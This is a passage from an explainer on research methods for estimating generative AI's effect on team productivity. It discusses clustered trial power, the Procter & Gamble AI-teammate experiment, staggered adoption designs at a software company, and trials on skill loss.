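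For 200 experts in teams of five with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the trial is only as informative as one with about 91 unrelated people (200 ÷ 2.2).

The smallest difference that a trial can reliably detect, in standard deviations of the outcome, is about

2.8 × √(2/k)

where k is the number of independent units in each arm. The square root is the standard error of the difference between the arms. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size.

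| Trial with 200 experts | Effective number per arm | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated people, randomized individually | 100 | 0.40 standard deviations |
| 40 teams of five, randomized as teams | 45 | 0.59 |
| 40 teams of five, about half of each team equipped | 143 | 0.33 |

The last trial is the most precise because it compares teammates with each other, so whatever they share cancels out. But it measures only the direct effect. If the standard deviation of monthly output is 4 points, this trial could detect a gap of 1.3 points and would easily detect the invented firm's misleading gap of 4. A trial that randomized whole teams could detect only an effect of 2.3 points or more, so it might well miss the true gain of 2. Detecting that gain reliably would take about 56 teams of five.

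Recruiting more people from the same teams doesn't help much. With a correlation of 0.3, a team of any size provides no more information than about 3.3 unrelated people (1 ÷ 0.3). Two hundred people count as about 30 unrelated people if they work in ten teams of twenty, and about 91 if they work in forty teams of five. If the INSEAD researchers randomized whole teams and the correlation there was also 0.3, their 316 employees count as about 107.

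Adding teams in which only half the members are treated reduces precision further. Baird and colleagues consider 100 groups of ten people with a correlation of 0.1. If half the groups are fully treated and the rest are untreated, the standard error of the whole-group effect is 0.087 standard deviations, and the smallest detectable effect is about 0.24. If only half the members of each treated group are treated, the smallest detectable effect rises to 0.27 for both treated and untreated members. The best design of this kind leaves between 41% and 50% of groups entirely untreated, because those groups serve as the comparison for both kinds of member.

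Measuring how spillovers change as more people are treated is much harder. One design, which Baird and colleagues optimized for several purposes at once, treats nobody in some groups, 21% of people in others and 88% in the rest. It could detect a change in the effect on treated people only if treating all of their colleagues, instead of almost none, would shift their output by at least about 0.6 standard deviations.

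A firm with only 40 teams that is deciding whether to buy the assistant for everyone should therefore give it to all members of a team or to none. Equipping only half the members of some teams would show whether non-users are worse off, but would leave too few other teams to measure the effect of equipping everyone.

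## How can the assistant's effect be separated from who is on the team?

In most firms, managers decide both who gets AI and who works with whom. A team may then do well because of its members, because of the assistant, or because the assistant suits those members.

### How strong people and AI end up in the same teams

Able people tend to work together even without AI. *Superstar Teams*, by Freund, models firms whose workers specialize in different tasks. Output is highest when colleagues excel at different things but have similar overall talent, so talented people gain most from talented colleagues and cluster in a few firms. Freund found industry-level patterns in German employment data that fit this model. Technology can add to the clustering. In a study of low-income countries, Porzio argues that skilled people gain most from advanced technology and so gather in the few niches that use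 it.

Managers produce the same pattern when they staff an AI project with their best people. A person's existing colleagues can also affect whether they adopt AI. *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research* (2023) found that earlier collaboration with computer scientists and AI experts strongly predicted whether a scientist adopted AI. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) estimates that junior scientists who adopt AI take 7.3 years to become established, compared with 8.7 years for others, but the difference may partly come from the collaborators the adopters already had.

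Access to AI can also change who joins a team later. If good people move to the team with the assistant, that team gains, but the firm as a whole may not, because its other teams lose them. To measure the effect on the same people, researchers should record who is on each team before assigning access, and keep counting people in their original teams even if they move. Adjusting for a team's ability after people have moved is riskier, because a team that attracted strong people without AI probably had some other advantage, which could bias the comparison.

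### When a team's make-up changes what AI does

In the invented department, AI users had more ability and stronger teammates than non-users, but AI helped strong and weak people equally. Team composition therefore biased the comparison between users and non-users but didn't change AI's effect. Randomizing access would remove that bias on average, even if the researchers didn't know who was strong.

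Suppose people work in pairs, and AI adds 2 points a month to a strong pair's output but 6 to a weak pair's. A randomized trial with equal numbers of each would correctly find an average gain of 4. But a firm in which nearly everyone is strong would gain little more than 2. To predict the firm's gain, researchers would have to measure members' ability before the trial and estimate the effect separately for each kind of pair.

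Ability at the job may not be the right thing to measure, though. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand, 2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with either traditional resources or a language model. Those with the model did better on average. Skill at drawing out, filtering and checking the model's answers predicted who gained most, but grades and prior knowledge did not.

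### The Procter & Gamble experiment

Researchers can also randomize whether someone has a teammate at all. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) did this at Procter & Gamble for *The Cybernetic Teammate*. The working paper covered 776 professionals, and the published version covers 791.

Between May and July 2024, each participant spent a day in an online workshop developing a proposal for a real need in their business unit, such as a new product or new packaging. Some worked alone, and others worked in randomly formed pairs of one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side. About half of each group had an assistant built on GPT-4 and an hour's training in using it. Experts graded each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing which condition it came from, and most proposals received several grades. Participants had a reason to try because business leaders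 would see the best proposals.

| | Proposals | Quality, in standard deviations | Share in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.245 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | +0.373 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | +0.392 | 15.0% |

If the gains from a teammate and from AI simply added up, pairs with AI would have scored 0.618. The difference between that and their actual score is the interaction:

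0.392 − 0.245 − 0.373 = −0.226

AI improved the work of people on their own by 0.373 and the work of pairs by only 0.147. However, the published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.55 to +0.10 for the interaction, so the gains from AI and from having a teammate may be additive. The experiment also doesn't clearly show that AI helped pairs, since a difference of 0.147 could easily arise by chance (p = 0.24).

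The interaction has the opposite sign for the very best proposals. Pairs with AI reached the top 10% more often than expected from the separate gains, by 3.6 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 10 points. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that AI and teamwork may be especially powerful together for exceptional work. But a pair takes up two people's time. If two people worked separately with AI, and each had an independent 7.7% chance of reaching the top 10%, the probability that at least one of their two proposals would do so is 1 − (1 − 0.077)², or 15%. That is the same as for a pair with AI, provided the firm can recognize the better proposal.

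The comparisons between AI and no AI are more reliable than those between pairs and individuals, because the researchers reassigned people to work alone when their partners didn't turn up. R&D specialists made up 60% of the people working alone but 50% of those in pairs, and the people working alone had spent nearly two years longer at the company. Participants with and without AI were similar within each format, so the estimates of AI's effect on individuals and on pairs are both sound, but they describe slightly different groups of people.

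A larger trial would be needed to settle whether the gains from AI and from having a teammate are additive. *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration* (De Stefano and Oseguera, 2026) describes a similar registered two-by-two trial with 330 freelancers, designed mainly to study how AI changes the way teammates consult each other. With about 55 individuals or pairs in each of the four groups, a simple comparison could reliably detect an interaction in quality only if it were at least about 0.75 standard deviations, more than three times the Procter & Gamble estimate.

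### Can AI stand in for a teammate?

On this task, people working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it, scoring 0.13 standard deviations higher with an interval of roughly −0.09 to +0.35. *The Cybernetic Teammate* tentatively attributes 60% of the gain from AI among people working alone to AI replacing things a teammate would provide. The other 40% is the part that pairs gained too (0.147 ÷ 0.373).

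The same numbers would appear if the assistant wrote most of the text in the proposals, and in many of them more than three-quarters of the sentences came from the AI. If both individuals and pairs hand in mostly AI text, the quality will be similar however many people are involved. A group of proposals written by AI alone would have tested this. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis, shows why such a group matters. Across 1,955 estimates, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 estimates that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

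Pairs may also have lost some of AI's benefit by sharing one screen. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment that counts against this explanation, because teams whose members each had their own AI did no better than teams that shared one. How a pair uses the assistant may matter more. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment with 388 employees of the retailer Gap Inc., every pair had Microsoft Copilot, but some had to follow a set procedure for using it together. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) reports that those pairs produced worse documents.

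It is also unclear how well a proposal's grade predicts a successful product. Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long as the others. Length showed no link to grade among proposals written without AI, but that may not hold for much longer documents. AI also raised the quality of the five initial ideas that each person or pair listed, which is better evidence that the substance improved. But participants with AI picked the best of their own ideas only about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI. A colleague's judgement could therefore be worth more over a long project than it was in one day.

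Most of the pairs were also new to each other and lacked the shared knowledge of an established team, which probably understates the value of a teammate. But participants had little experience of prompting and used 2024 models, which probably understates what AI can do now. The results may also not extend to more specialized work. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops with 54 people. AI improved teams' assessments of a chatbot companion but had little effect on the quality of their assessments of a system for allocating kidneys. With so few teams, this is only weak evidence, but the work of many expert teams is more like the kidney task.

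### Replacing a colleague with an AI agent

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) paired 2,234 Americans recruited online with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, edit the text and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an ad. The researchers told participants only afterwards whether their partner was human.

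People with an AI partner produced 50% more ads per worker than people in human pairs. But human pairs made more ads in total, about 7.7 per pair compared with 5.8 for a person with an AI partner, judging by the published counts. Replacing one of the two people with AI therefore halved the human labour and cut the pair's output by a quarter.

The study doesn't measure uplift over working without AI. Nobody worked alone, as Ju and Aral acknowledge, so a person with no partner might also have made 5.8 ads. Human pairs could also use an AI image generator. The researchers excluded 83 human pairs, 14% of the total, because one partner didn't finish. An AI partner never drops out, so this exclusion probably makes human pairs look better in the comparison.

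Raters scored the text of the ads made with an agent 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the images 0.14 points lower. Those ads were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 ads on the social network X, where people saw them about 4.9 million times. They found no clear difference in clicks, cost per click or the time people spent reading the report. The interval for the click rate runs from about 6% lower with AI to 4% higher. Higher scores for the text therefore didn't lead to clearly better results, which is a reason for caution about the Procter & Gamble proposals.

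Ju and Aral also report that, among people with an AI partner, those who kept their messages to the task made better ads. But participants chose how to write to their partners, so this may only mean that more capable people write that way.

### What each person adds to a team

When a team produces a joint result, it is hard to know who contributed what. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, dealt with this by putting the same people into several random teams. They tested 255 people individually on three kinds of problem, then tested them in 343 teams of three. Each person joined up to four teams. For each kind of problem, they used members' own scores to predict the team's score:

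team score = α × sum of members' own scores + residual

A person's "team player" score is the average residual of the teams they joined, meaning each team's actual result minus its predicted one. One team isn't enough to estimate the score, because a surprisingly good result could come from any of its three members or from how well they got on. But if Ana's teams keep beating the prediction whoever else is on them, Ana is probably the reason.

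A person one standard deviation higher on this measure raised the team's score by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% as much as the same difference in task skill. Team players were better at reading emotions but didn't have higher IQs. Firms that match teams only on technical skill will therefore miss some differences between the teams.

The scores are too noisy to rank individuals. Suppose the residual for each of Ana's teams varies by 0.5 standard deviations for reasons unrelated to her. Averaging over four teams reduces the error to 0.25, which is still about twice the typical difference between people. It would take about 15 teams to reduce the error to 0.13, roughly the size of that difference.

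People who are good with colleagues may also be good with AI. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had 249 people each lead six random teams of humans, as well as teams of AI agents, through similar puzzles. Leaders' scores in the two settings correlated at 0.81 after correction for noise. Using an assistant at work differs from directing AI agents in a puzzle, but if the skills overlap, a manager who gives AI to the best team leaders may also be choosing the people who will benefit most. An accurate estimate of the benefit to their teams would then overstate the benefit to other teams.

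### Reassembling teams with and without AI

To find out whom AI helps, researchers can repeatedly form new teams at random and flip a coin each time to decide whether a team gets AI. In a hypothetical firm, half the staff are strong, half are weak, and everyone works in pairs. The last three columns show three possible patterns in how many points AI adds.

| Pair | Output without AI | AI helps weak members more | AI helps strong members more | AI helps mixed pairs more |
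|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong | 16 | +2 | +6 | +2 |
| One strong, one weak | 12 | +4 | +4 | +6 |
| Two weak | 8 | +6 | +2 | +2 |
| **Average over random pairs** | **12** | **+4** | **+4** | **+4** |

Half of all random pairs are mixed, so the average gain is 4 points under every pattern. A trial that reports only the average can't tell them apart. If AI's benefit depends only on each member separately, the gain in mixed pairs will be halfway between the gains in the other two kinds of pair. The effect of the combination is therefore

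gain in mixed pairs − ½ × (gain in strong pairs + gain in weak pairs)

This is zero in the first two patterns and 6 − 2 = 4 in the last. A combination effect might arise if weak members use AI to draft more and strong members catch the errors.

In the first two patterns, the firm gains an average of 4 points per pair from AI however it pairs people up. In the last pattern, it gains 6 if it always pairs a strong person with a weak one, but only 2 if strong people work together. A trial in a firm that already separates strong and weak people would find a gain of 2, and without mixed pairs it couldn't measure the larger gain from mixing them.

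Comparing AI's benefit across kinds of people takes far fewer teams than measuring it for each individual. If Ana joins two teams with AI and two without, the error in her estimated benefit is 0.5 standard deviations under the earlier assumption. Averaging over many people in each category removes much of this error.

The Procter & Gamble study allows a rough comparison of this kind, though it didn't reassemble teams. AI improved the solo proposals of people who regularly develop products by 0.43 standard deviations, and those of people less used to such work by 0.32. These results don't suggest that AI helps less experienced people more, but the difference between the two groups is well within the margin of error.

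Repeatedly reassigning people to new teams has drawbacks. People may carry habits from a team with AI into their next team without it, so researchers have to randomize the order in which each person works with and without AI. Members of newly formed teams also barely know each other, so this design suits short tasks better than year-long projects.

### Why staffing records can mislead

People also move between teams in the ordinary course of work. Bonhomme (2021), in *Teams*, uses such moves to estimate what each worker contributes. If Ben replaces Ana on a team and output rises by 2 points, Ben contributes 2 points more than Ana, apart from chance. For teams of a given size, an analyst could extend the simplest version of this method to AI:

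team output = sum of members' usual contributions + τ × AI + other influences

Here τ is the estimated effect of AI. The equation accounts for lasting differences in ability, but it requires that staffing and access to AI don't depend on the other influences. Bonhomme notes that this kind of assumption fails if people know something about a project's prospects before they join it.

Suppose Dana's team usually produces 12 points. Her manager learns that a client has simplified a project, which will add 3 points, and moves the team onto it to show off the new AI assistant. The assistant adds another 2 points, so the team produces 17, and the regression attributes all 5 extra points to AI. Controlling for Dana's ability doesn't fix this, because 3 of those points came from the project.

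The method also assumes that each person's contribution stays constant. Bonhomme uses at most five years of data to make this more plausible, but an expert's contribution can change much faster while they are learning to work with AI. If managers move people onto AI teams just as those people are improving, the improvement will look like an effect of the assistant.

Strong people may also produce more together than the sum of their separate contributions, as Bonhomme found among economists and inventors. If managers put strong people together on AI projects, a regression that only adds up individual contributions will also include that extra output in its estimate of AI's effect.

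The method also can't separate the contributions of two people who always work together. Similarly, if a team member always has the assistant, its effect on their output can't be estimated from their records alone. The estimate then depends on people who worked both with and without AI, and in ordinary staffing data, managers often chose who switched and when. A firm can avoid this selection by settling its teams first and then randomly choosing which teams get AI.

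## How can learning over time be separated from the assistant's effect?

Even if a team keeps the same members for a year, its results with an assistant can change for four reasons. The members get better at using the assistant. Its maker replaces the model with a better one. The organization around the team changes, perhaps by adding automatic code review. And the members' skill at working without the assistant may grow, or fade from lack of practice. The developers who returned for METR's second experiment, where AI sped them up after slowing them down in the first, had both newer tools and more months of practice, so we can't tell from their results which of the two helped.

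What a firm should do depends on why results improved. If the improvement came from practice, new users will need time to catch up, and training may shorten that time. If it came from better models, a team that starts next year may do as well as one that started last year. If it came from changes in the organization, another firm that buys the same assistant may not get the same result.

### Practice, adoption date and calendar date

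A simple identity causes much of the difficulty:

months of practice = today's date − adoption date

A researcher who knows two of these knows the third, so the data can't show what each contributes separately. Suppose the benefit of AI, in percent, follows

benefit = p × practice + d × date + c × adoption date

with all three in months, counting from January. Under explanation A, each month of practice adds 2 points and nothing else matters (p = 2, d = 0, c = 0). Under explanation B, practice is worthless. Better models add 2 points a month for everyone, but people who adopt later benefit less, by 2 points for each month they waited (p = 0, d = 2, c = −2).

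| Started | Observed in | Benefit under A | Benefit under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | April | 3 × 2 = 6% | 3 × 2 = 6% |
| January | July | 6 × 2 = 12% | 6 × 2 = 12% |
| April | July | 3 × 2 = 6% | 6 × 2 − 3 × 2 = 6% |

The two explanations predict the same result in every row and would do so in any other month, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of activity logs from 400 developers who used AI and 400 who didn't. The AI users wrote much more code and also deleted much more. But during those two years the developers also gained practice, new models came out and workplaces changed, and nobody assigned the developers to use AI.

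Only an intervention can distinguish the explanations. If the firm kept the same model version for a year, the benefit would keep growing under A and stop growing under B. If it chose starting dates at random, the April starters would on average be as keen and able as the January starters. Comparing the two groups in July, when both have the same model, would then show the effect of three extra months of practice.

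Neither fix is complete. Participants kept on an old model may also use a newer one outside the study. Even with random starting dates, people who learned on a weaker model may have formed different habits, such as checking everything. Neither fix measures changes in people's unaided skill, which requires testing both users and people who never had the assistant, all without AI.

### First use and repeated use

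The definitions that Wang and Baiocchi proposed in July 2026 turn this into a trial design. Their notation records each person's whole history of access. With 1 for a period with AI and 0 for a period without it, the effects in the fourth period are:

| Effect | Symbol | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | δ | Y(0001) − Y(0000) |
| Habituation | Δ | Y(1111) − Y(0001) |
| Global | τ | Y(1111) − Y(0000) |
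| Skilling | λ | Y(1110) − Y(0000) |

Y(0001) is the result of someone who first gets AI in period four. Each comparison is between results measured in the same period, which separates the effect of practice from the effect of the date. Because τ = δ + Δ, only six combinations of signs are possible if none of the three terms is zero, and each has a different meaning.

| Immediate | Habituation | Global | Meaning |
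|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | Helps at once, and more with repeated use |
| + | − | + | Helps at once, then less, but still helps |
| + | − | − | Helps at first, but ends up doing harm |
| − | − | − | Harms at once, and more with repeated use |
| − | + | + | Harms at first, but ends up helping |
| − | + | − | Harms at once, then less, but still harms |

If the assistant harms people at first and helps them later, Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic training before anyone uses it for real decisions, or making it easier to learn. If its benefit fades, researchers can't tell from the signs of the effects whether people have come to trust it too much or to ignore it, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews.

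The change in the global effect since the start of a trial also splits into two parts:

τ at time t − τ at time 1 = (δ at time t − δ at time 1) + Δ at time t

Suppose the immediate effect is 1.0 point in January and 1.8 in July, and the habituation effect in July is 0.6. The global effect has then risen by 1.4 points, from 1.0 to 2.4. Of that rise, 0.6 comes from repeated use and 0.8 from something that also helps first-time users. Wang and Baiocchi assume the algorithm stays fixed, so in their setting the 0.8 reflects changes in the people or the work. With a chatbot that its maker keeps updating, it would also include improvements to the model.

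A proposed "stepped double wedge" trial is designed to estimate all four effects. Some people always have AI and some never do. Others start without it and gain access at randomly chosen times, and the rest start with it and lose it at randomly chosen times. For a trial with five periods and 100 people, the proposed formula assigns about 15 people to no AI, 12 to AI throughout, 42 to gaining access later and 30 to losing it. By the last period, only the 27 people in the first two groups help to estimate the global effect. A trial that gave half the people AI would use all 100, but it couldn't separate first use from habituation or measure unaided skill.

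Randomizing each task, as METR did, has a different weakness, which is that people get less practice with the assistant. In the invented department, six months of practice raise the assistant's benefit from 1.0 to 1.6 points. If people may use it on only half their tasks, and practice builds up with use, they get three months' practice in that time, and the trial would measure a benefit of 1.3 points. If using AI also changes how well people work without it, the tasks done without AI no longer show how people would perform if they had never used it.

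### Comparing people who adopt at different times

Most firms never run such a trial, but their staff do start at different times. A staggered difference-in-differences study takes each adopter's change in output and subtracts the change among people who hadn't adopted over the same months:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

The two subtractions remove lasting differences in ability and anything that affected everyone equally, as do the separate levels for each engineer and week in the GitHub Copilot study at Microsoft. The remaining difference is the effect of adoption if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. Economists call this condition the parallel-trends assumption.

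The best-known early example is *Generative AI at Work* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. It was published in 2025 but is based on a rollout that began in 2020. A software company gave customer-support agents an assistant, built on a version of GPT-3, that suggested replies during chats. Agents needed training first, and managers sent only a few from each team at a time to avoid disrupting service, so start dates varied. Across 5,172 agents, access raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15%. The gain was about 30% for the least experienced and least skilled agents, and close to zero for the most experienced. Agents with two months on the job and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months and no assistant.

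That last comparison shows why practice at the job and practice with the assistant need separate measurements. Comparing new agents only with their own earlier results would have counted part of what anyone learns in the first few months of support work as an effect of the assistant. But managers didn't choose at random whom to train first, so the estimate still depends on the assumption of parallel trends.

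Standard regressions for this design are biased when the benefit grows over time. For example, suppose Ana and Ben each produce 10 points a month without the assistant. Ana adopts it in February and Ben in March, and it adds 2 points in each person's first month of use and 4 in the second.

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 12 |

Between February and March, Ben's output rises by 2 because he adopted the assistant. Ana's also rises by 2, because her benefit is still growing. If the regression uses Ana as the comparison for Ben, it will estimate that the assistant had no effect on him. Newer methods, including one by Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, avoid this by comparing adopters only with people who haven't adopted yet or never do.

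The size of the error can't be measured in real data, because nobody knows the true effect. Alenezi (2026), in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, simulated 5,000 software teams over a year and ran each team that adopted AI a second time without it, which gives the true effect. The study measured how often teams deployed new software and what percentage of those deployments failed.

| Method | Rise in failure rate, percentage points | Rise in number of deployments |
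|---|---|---|
| True effect | 4.14 | 21% |
| Adopters before and after | 4.53 | 22% |
| Standard regression | 3.82 | 18% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 4.33 | 21% |

The standard regression underestimated both effects, and its margins of error excluded the true values. The simple before-and-after comparison overstated the rise in failures because failures were becoming more common everywhere. Detecting the rise in deployments took about 12 teams, detecting the rise in failures took about 48, and finding out whether the rise in failures depended on a team's engineering capability took nearly 400.

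These errors are small, but the simulation made estimation easier in two ways. It assigned adoption dates instead of letting teams choose them, and it modelled each team separately, so one team's AI use never created work for another. In real companies, selection and spillovers could easily affect the estimates more than the choice of regression does.

### A company that told its engineers to double their output

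In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened, using company records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs from Cursor and Claude Code. The company paid for unlimited use of these tools, so the researchers regard the results as closer to an upper bound than an average.

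It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Developers don't seem to have raised the count by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

Comparing users with non-users would have been badly misleading, because early adopters were already nearly two standard deviations more productive before they adopted. He and colleagues therefore used the staggered design, with 451 adopters and 113 developers who never adopted. They needed the second group because, by the identity above, the developer and the calendar month together determine how long an adopter has used AI. With adopters alone, a model with a separate level for each developer and each month could not estimate the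 effect of practice without further assumptions.

In their main estimate, output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted AI, then rose further with accumulated use, measured by the developer's cumulative AI-written lines. At April 2026 levels of use, the two effects together raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level.

The second part is less certain. Someone who ships a lot of code also accumulates a lot of AI-written lines, so high output may cause high accumulated use rather than result from it. He and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the link as an association. The average gain also didn't grow steadily with time. It was 1.32 times after three months, 1.27 after six and 1.41 after nine. Heavy users' output roughly tripled while light users gained nothing, but the researchers sorted developers into these groups by how much they used AI after adopting it. If learning explains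 the later gains, it occurred among people who chose to use AI heavily, and may not occur in someone whose manager makes them use it.

The estimate also varies with the method. The figures below treat adoption as a single step, without a separate term for accumulated use.

| Method | Rise in pull requests after adoption |
|---|---|
| One adjustment for the period after the mandate | 42% |
| A separate adjustment for every month | 22% |
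| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 18%, not statistically significant |
| A similar method by Borusyak and colleagues | 14%, borderline |

The last two figures are lower than the second, although the known bias of standard regressions would make them higher, as in the simulation. A likely reason is the comparison group, because almost everyone had adopted by early 2026 and the output of the few who hadn't was rising too. He and colleagues think the last two methods understate the effect because they treat that general rise as a change over time unrelated to adoption. The rise may have come partly from AI, since 36 of the 113 "never-adopters" had written at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made. Counting them as adopters raises the first estimate from 42% to about 51%.

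### When non-adopters have to review the extra code

The total number of pull requests at the company more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load per reviewer doubled. This is also a problem for the estimate. A staggered comparison uses non-adopters' output to estimate what adopters would have produced without AI. If non-adopters write less because they're reviewing colleagues' AI-written code, their output is no longer a valid baseline.

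Suppose AI lets an adopter write 4 more pull requests a month, but everyone loses some time to the extra reviewing.

| Pull requests lost to extra reviewing | Adopters' change | Non-adopters' change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by adopters, 1 by non-adopters | +3 | −1 | 4 |
| 1 by adopters, 2 by non-adopters | +3 | −2 | 5 |

In the first row, the shared loss cancels out, as it does in a trial that varies access only within teams. In the second row, non-adopters do more of the reviewing, so the estimate is too high even as a measure of the direct effect. Adjusting for calendar month doesn't fix this, because it removes only the part of the burden that everyone shares.

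It isn't clear how heavy the burden on reviewers was. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about as many pull requests as before and approved twice as many without comment. Doubling quick approvals takes much less time than doubling careful reviews, though it may cost the company more later if reviewers miss bugs. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, but He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many kinds of defect.

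They conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 and 2.09. The lower figure applies if none of the increase shared by all developers came from AI, and the higher figure applies if all of it did. The true figure could be below 1.5 if AI's shared effect was negative, for instance because extra reviewing slowed everyone down while something else raised output. Comparing non-adopters who reviewed many pull requests from AI users with non-adopters who reviewed few would give some indication of whether reviewing had this effect.

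### Better practice or better models?

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, come closest to separating the effect of practice from that of better models, though without an experiment. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each AI adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because a developer from the same year might have been using AI undetected. The estimated effect of AI therefore includes anything else that changed for developers between the two years.

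Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits by 36%. Agents that work alongside the developer raised it by 109%, and agents that work on their own added commits equal to another 34% of the developer's earlier output. But developers who took up autocomplete in 2022 had been making about 18 commits a week, compared with about 6 for the two later groups of adopters, and less active developers show larger percentage gains with every tool. Part of the growth could therefore come from a change in who adopted the tools.

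Learning over time probably doesn't explain most of the difference in gains between autocomplete and agents that work alongside people. The most active quarter of developers started from similar levels in the two periods, about 24 commits a week for autocomplete and 21 for agents, but gained 21% with autocomplete and 62% with agents. Commits overstate the progress in finished software, since the three kinds of tool together raised commits by about 180% but releases by only 30%.

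Demirer and colleagues studied people who started using a tool within three weeks of its release to see whether practice or new models explained the growth in gains after adoption. For early adopters of Claude Code, the gain fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's newest models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Early adopters of autocomplete, whose underlying model didn't change during the study, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models drove most of the growth.

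Everyone in such a group has had the same amount of practice on any given date, so only the timing of a change can help separate learning from the effect of a new model. Learning is usually gradual, so a sudden jump right after a release looks more like the effect of a new model. But the data end in late December, so they show the jump for only about a month, and the tool itself or the developers' projects may have changed at the same time.

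He and colleagues got a different answer at their company. After Opus 4.5 arrived, AI users' output rose no faster than that of non-users. This is weak evidence against the model's importance, because a gain shared by both groups, for instance from better automatic review, would not show up in the comparison. There were also few non-users left by then, and only 36 developers had a month without recorded AI use after the next release, Opus 4.6. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because neither observes how experienced AI users would have done over the same months without the new model. A firm would learn more by randomly giving some of those users the model a few months late.

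Averages across published studies don't separate learning over time from the assistant's effect. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined 14 productivity studies of programming and found a gain of 0.33 standard deviations. The running average didn't increase as they added studies from 2022 to 2025, which they take as a hint that better models may not be the main source of gains. However, the gain was 0.73 in laboratories, 0.19 in companies and almost zero in open-source projects. If later studies used more demanding settings, better models could have increased the benefit without increasing the average.

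### What people can do once the assistant is gone

The gap between work with AI and work without it can grow because people get worse at working without it. Suppose an analyst writes 10 reports a month without AI and 12 with it. A year later she still writes 12 with it but would manage only 8 without it, so her measured uplift has doubled from 2 reports a month to 4.

Brynjolfsson and his coauthors looked for such changes in unaided skill by studying unexpected outages, when the assistant stopped giving suggestions. Agents who had used it for some time still handled chats faster than before they had it. The effect was larger among agents who had used it longer and among those who had followed its suggestions closely. This suggests that agents had learned from the assistant. Outages are a better test than Italy's ban on ChatGPT in one respect, because agents had no time to prepare or find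 a substitute. But an agent who had saved the assistant's best replies could have been faster during an outage without learning much, and an outage is too short to show whether the skill lasts.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews randomized trials, which have had mixed results. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students either ordinary mathematics practice, a GPT-4 chatbot, or a version designed to give hints instead of answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without AI, those students scored 17% lower than students who had never had it, a loss that practice scores alone would not have revealed. The hints version raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam.

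Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran Anthropic's trial, in which software engineers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz afterwards and didn't finish the work significantly faster. Screen recordings suggested that engineers who used AI to understand the code learned more than those who handed the task over to it. But the engineers chose how to use it, so the better learners may have been more interested or more able to begin with.

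Other trials in Fan's review found effects in both directions. In one with 211 participants, AI access raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In a set of trials with 1,222 people, AI lowered unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. Fan thinks the outcome seems to depend on whether people do the thinking themselves, although no trial has yet randomized that directly. Researchers can randomize which version of the assistant people get, but people may still use a hints tool lazily or check a full answer with care.

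It also matters whether students can use AI in the final test. Across 10 studies, Maier and colleagues found an average effect on programming exams of 0.14 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.18 to +0.47. In 7 of the studies nobody could use AI in the exam, while in the other 3 the AI group still could, and the results differed significantly between the two kinds of study. An exam taken with AI measures assisted output, so it can't show whether the student has learned to program.

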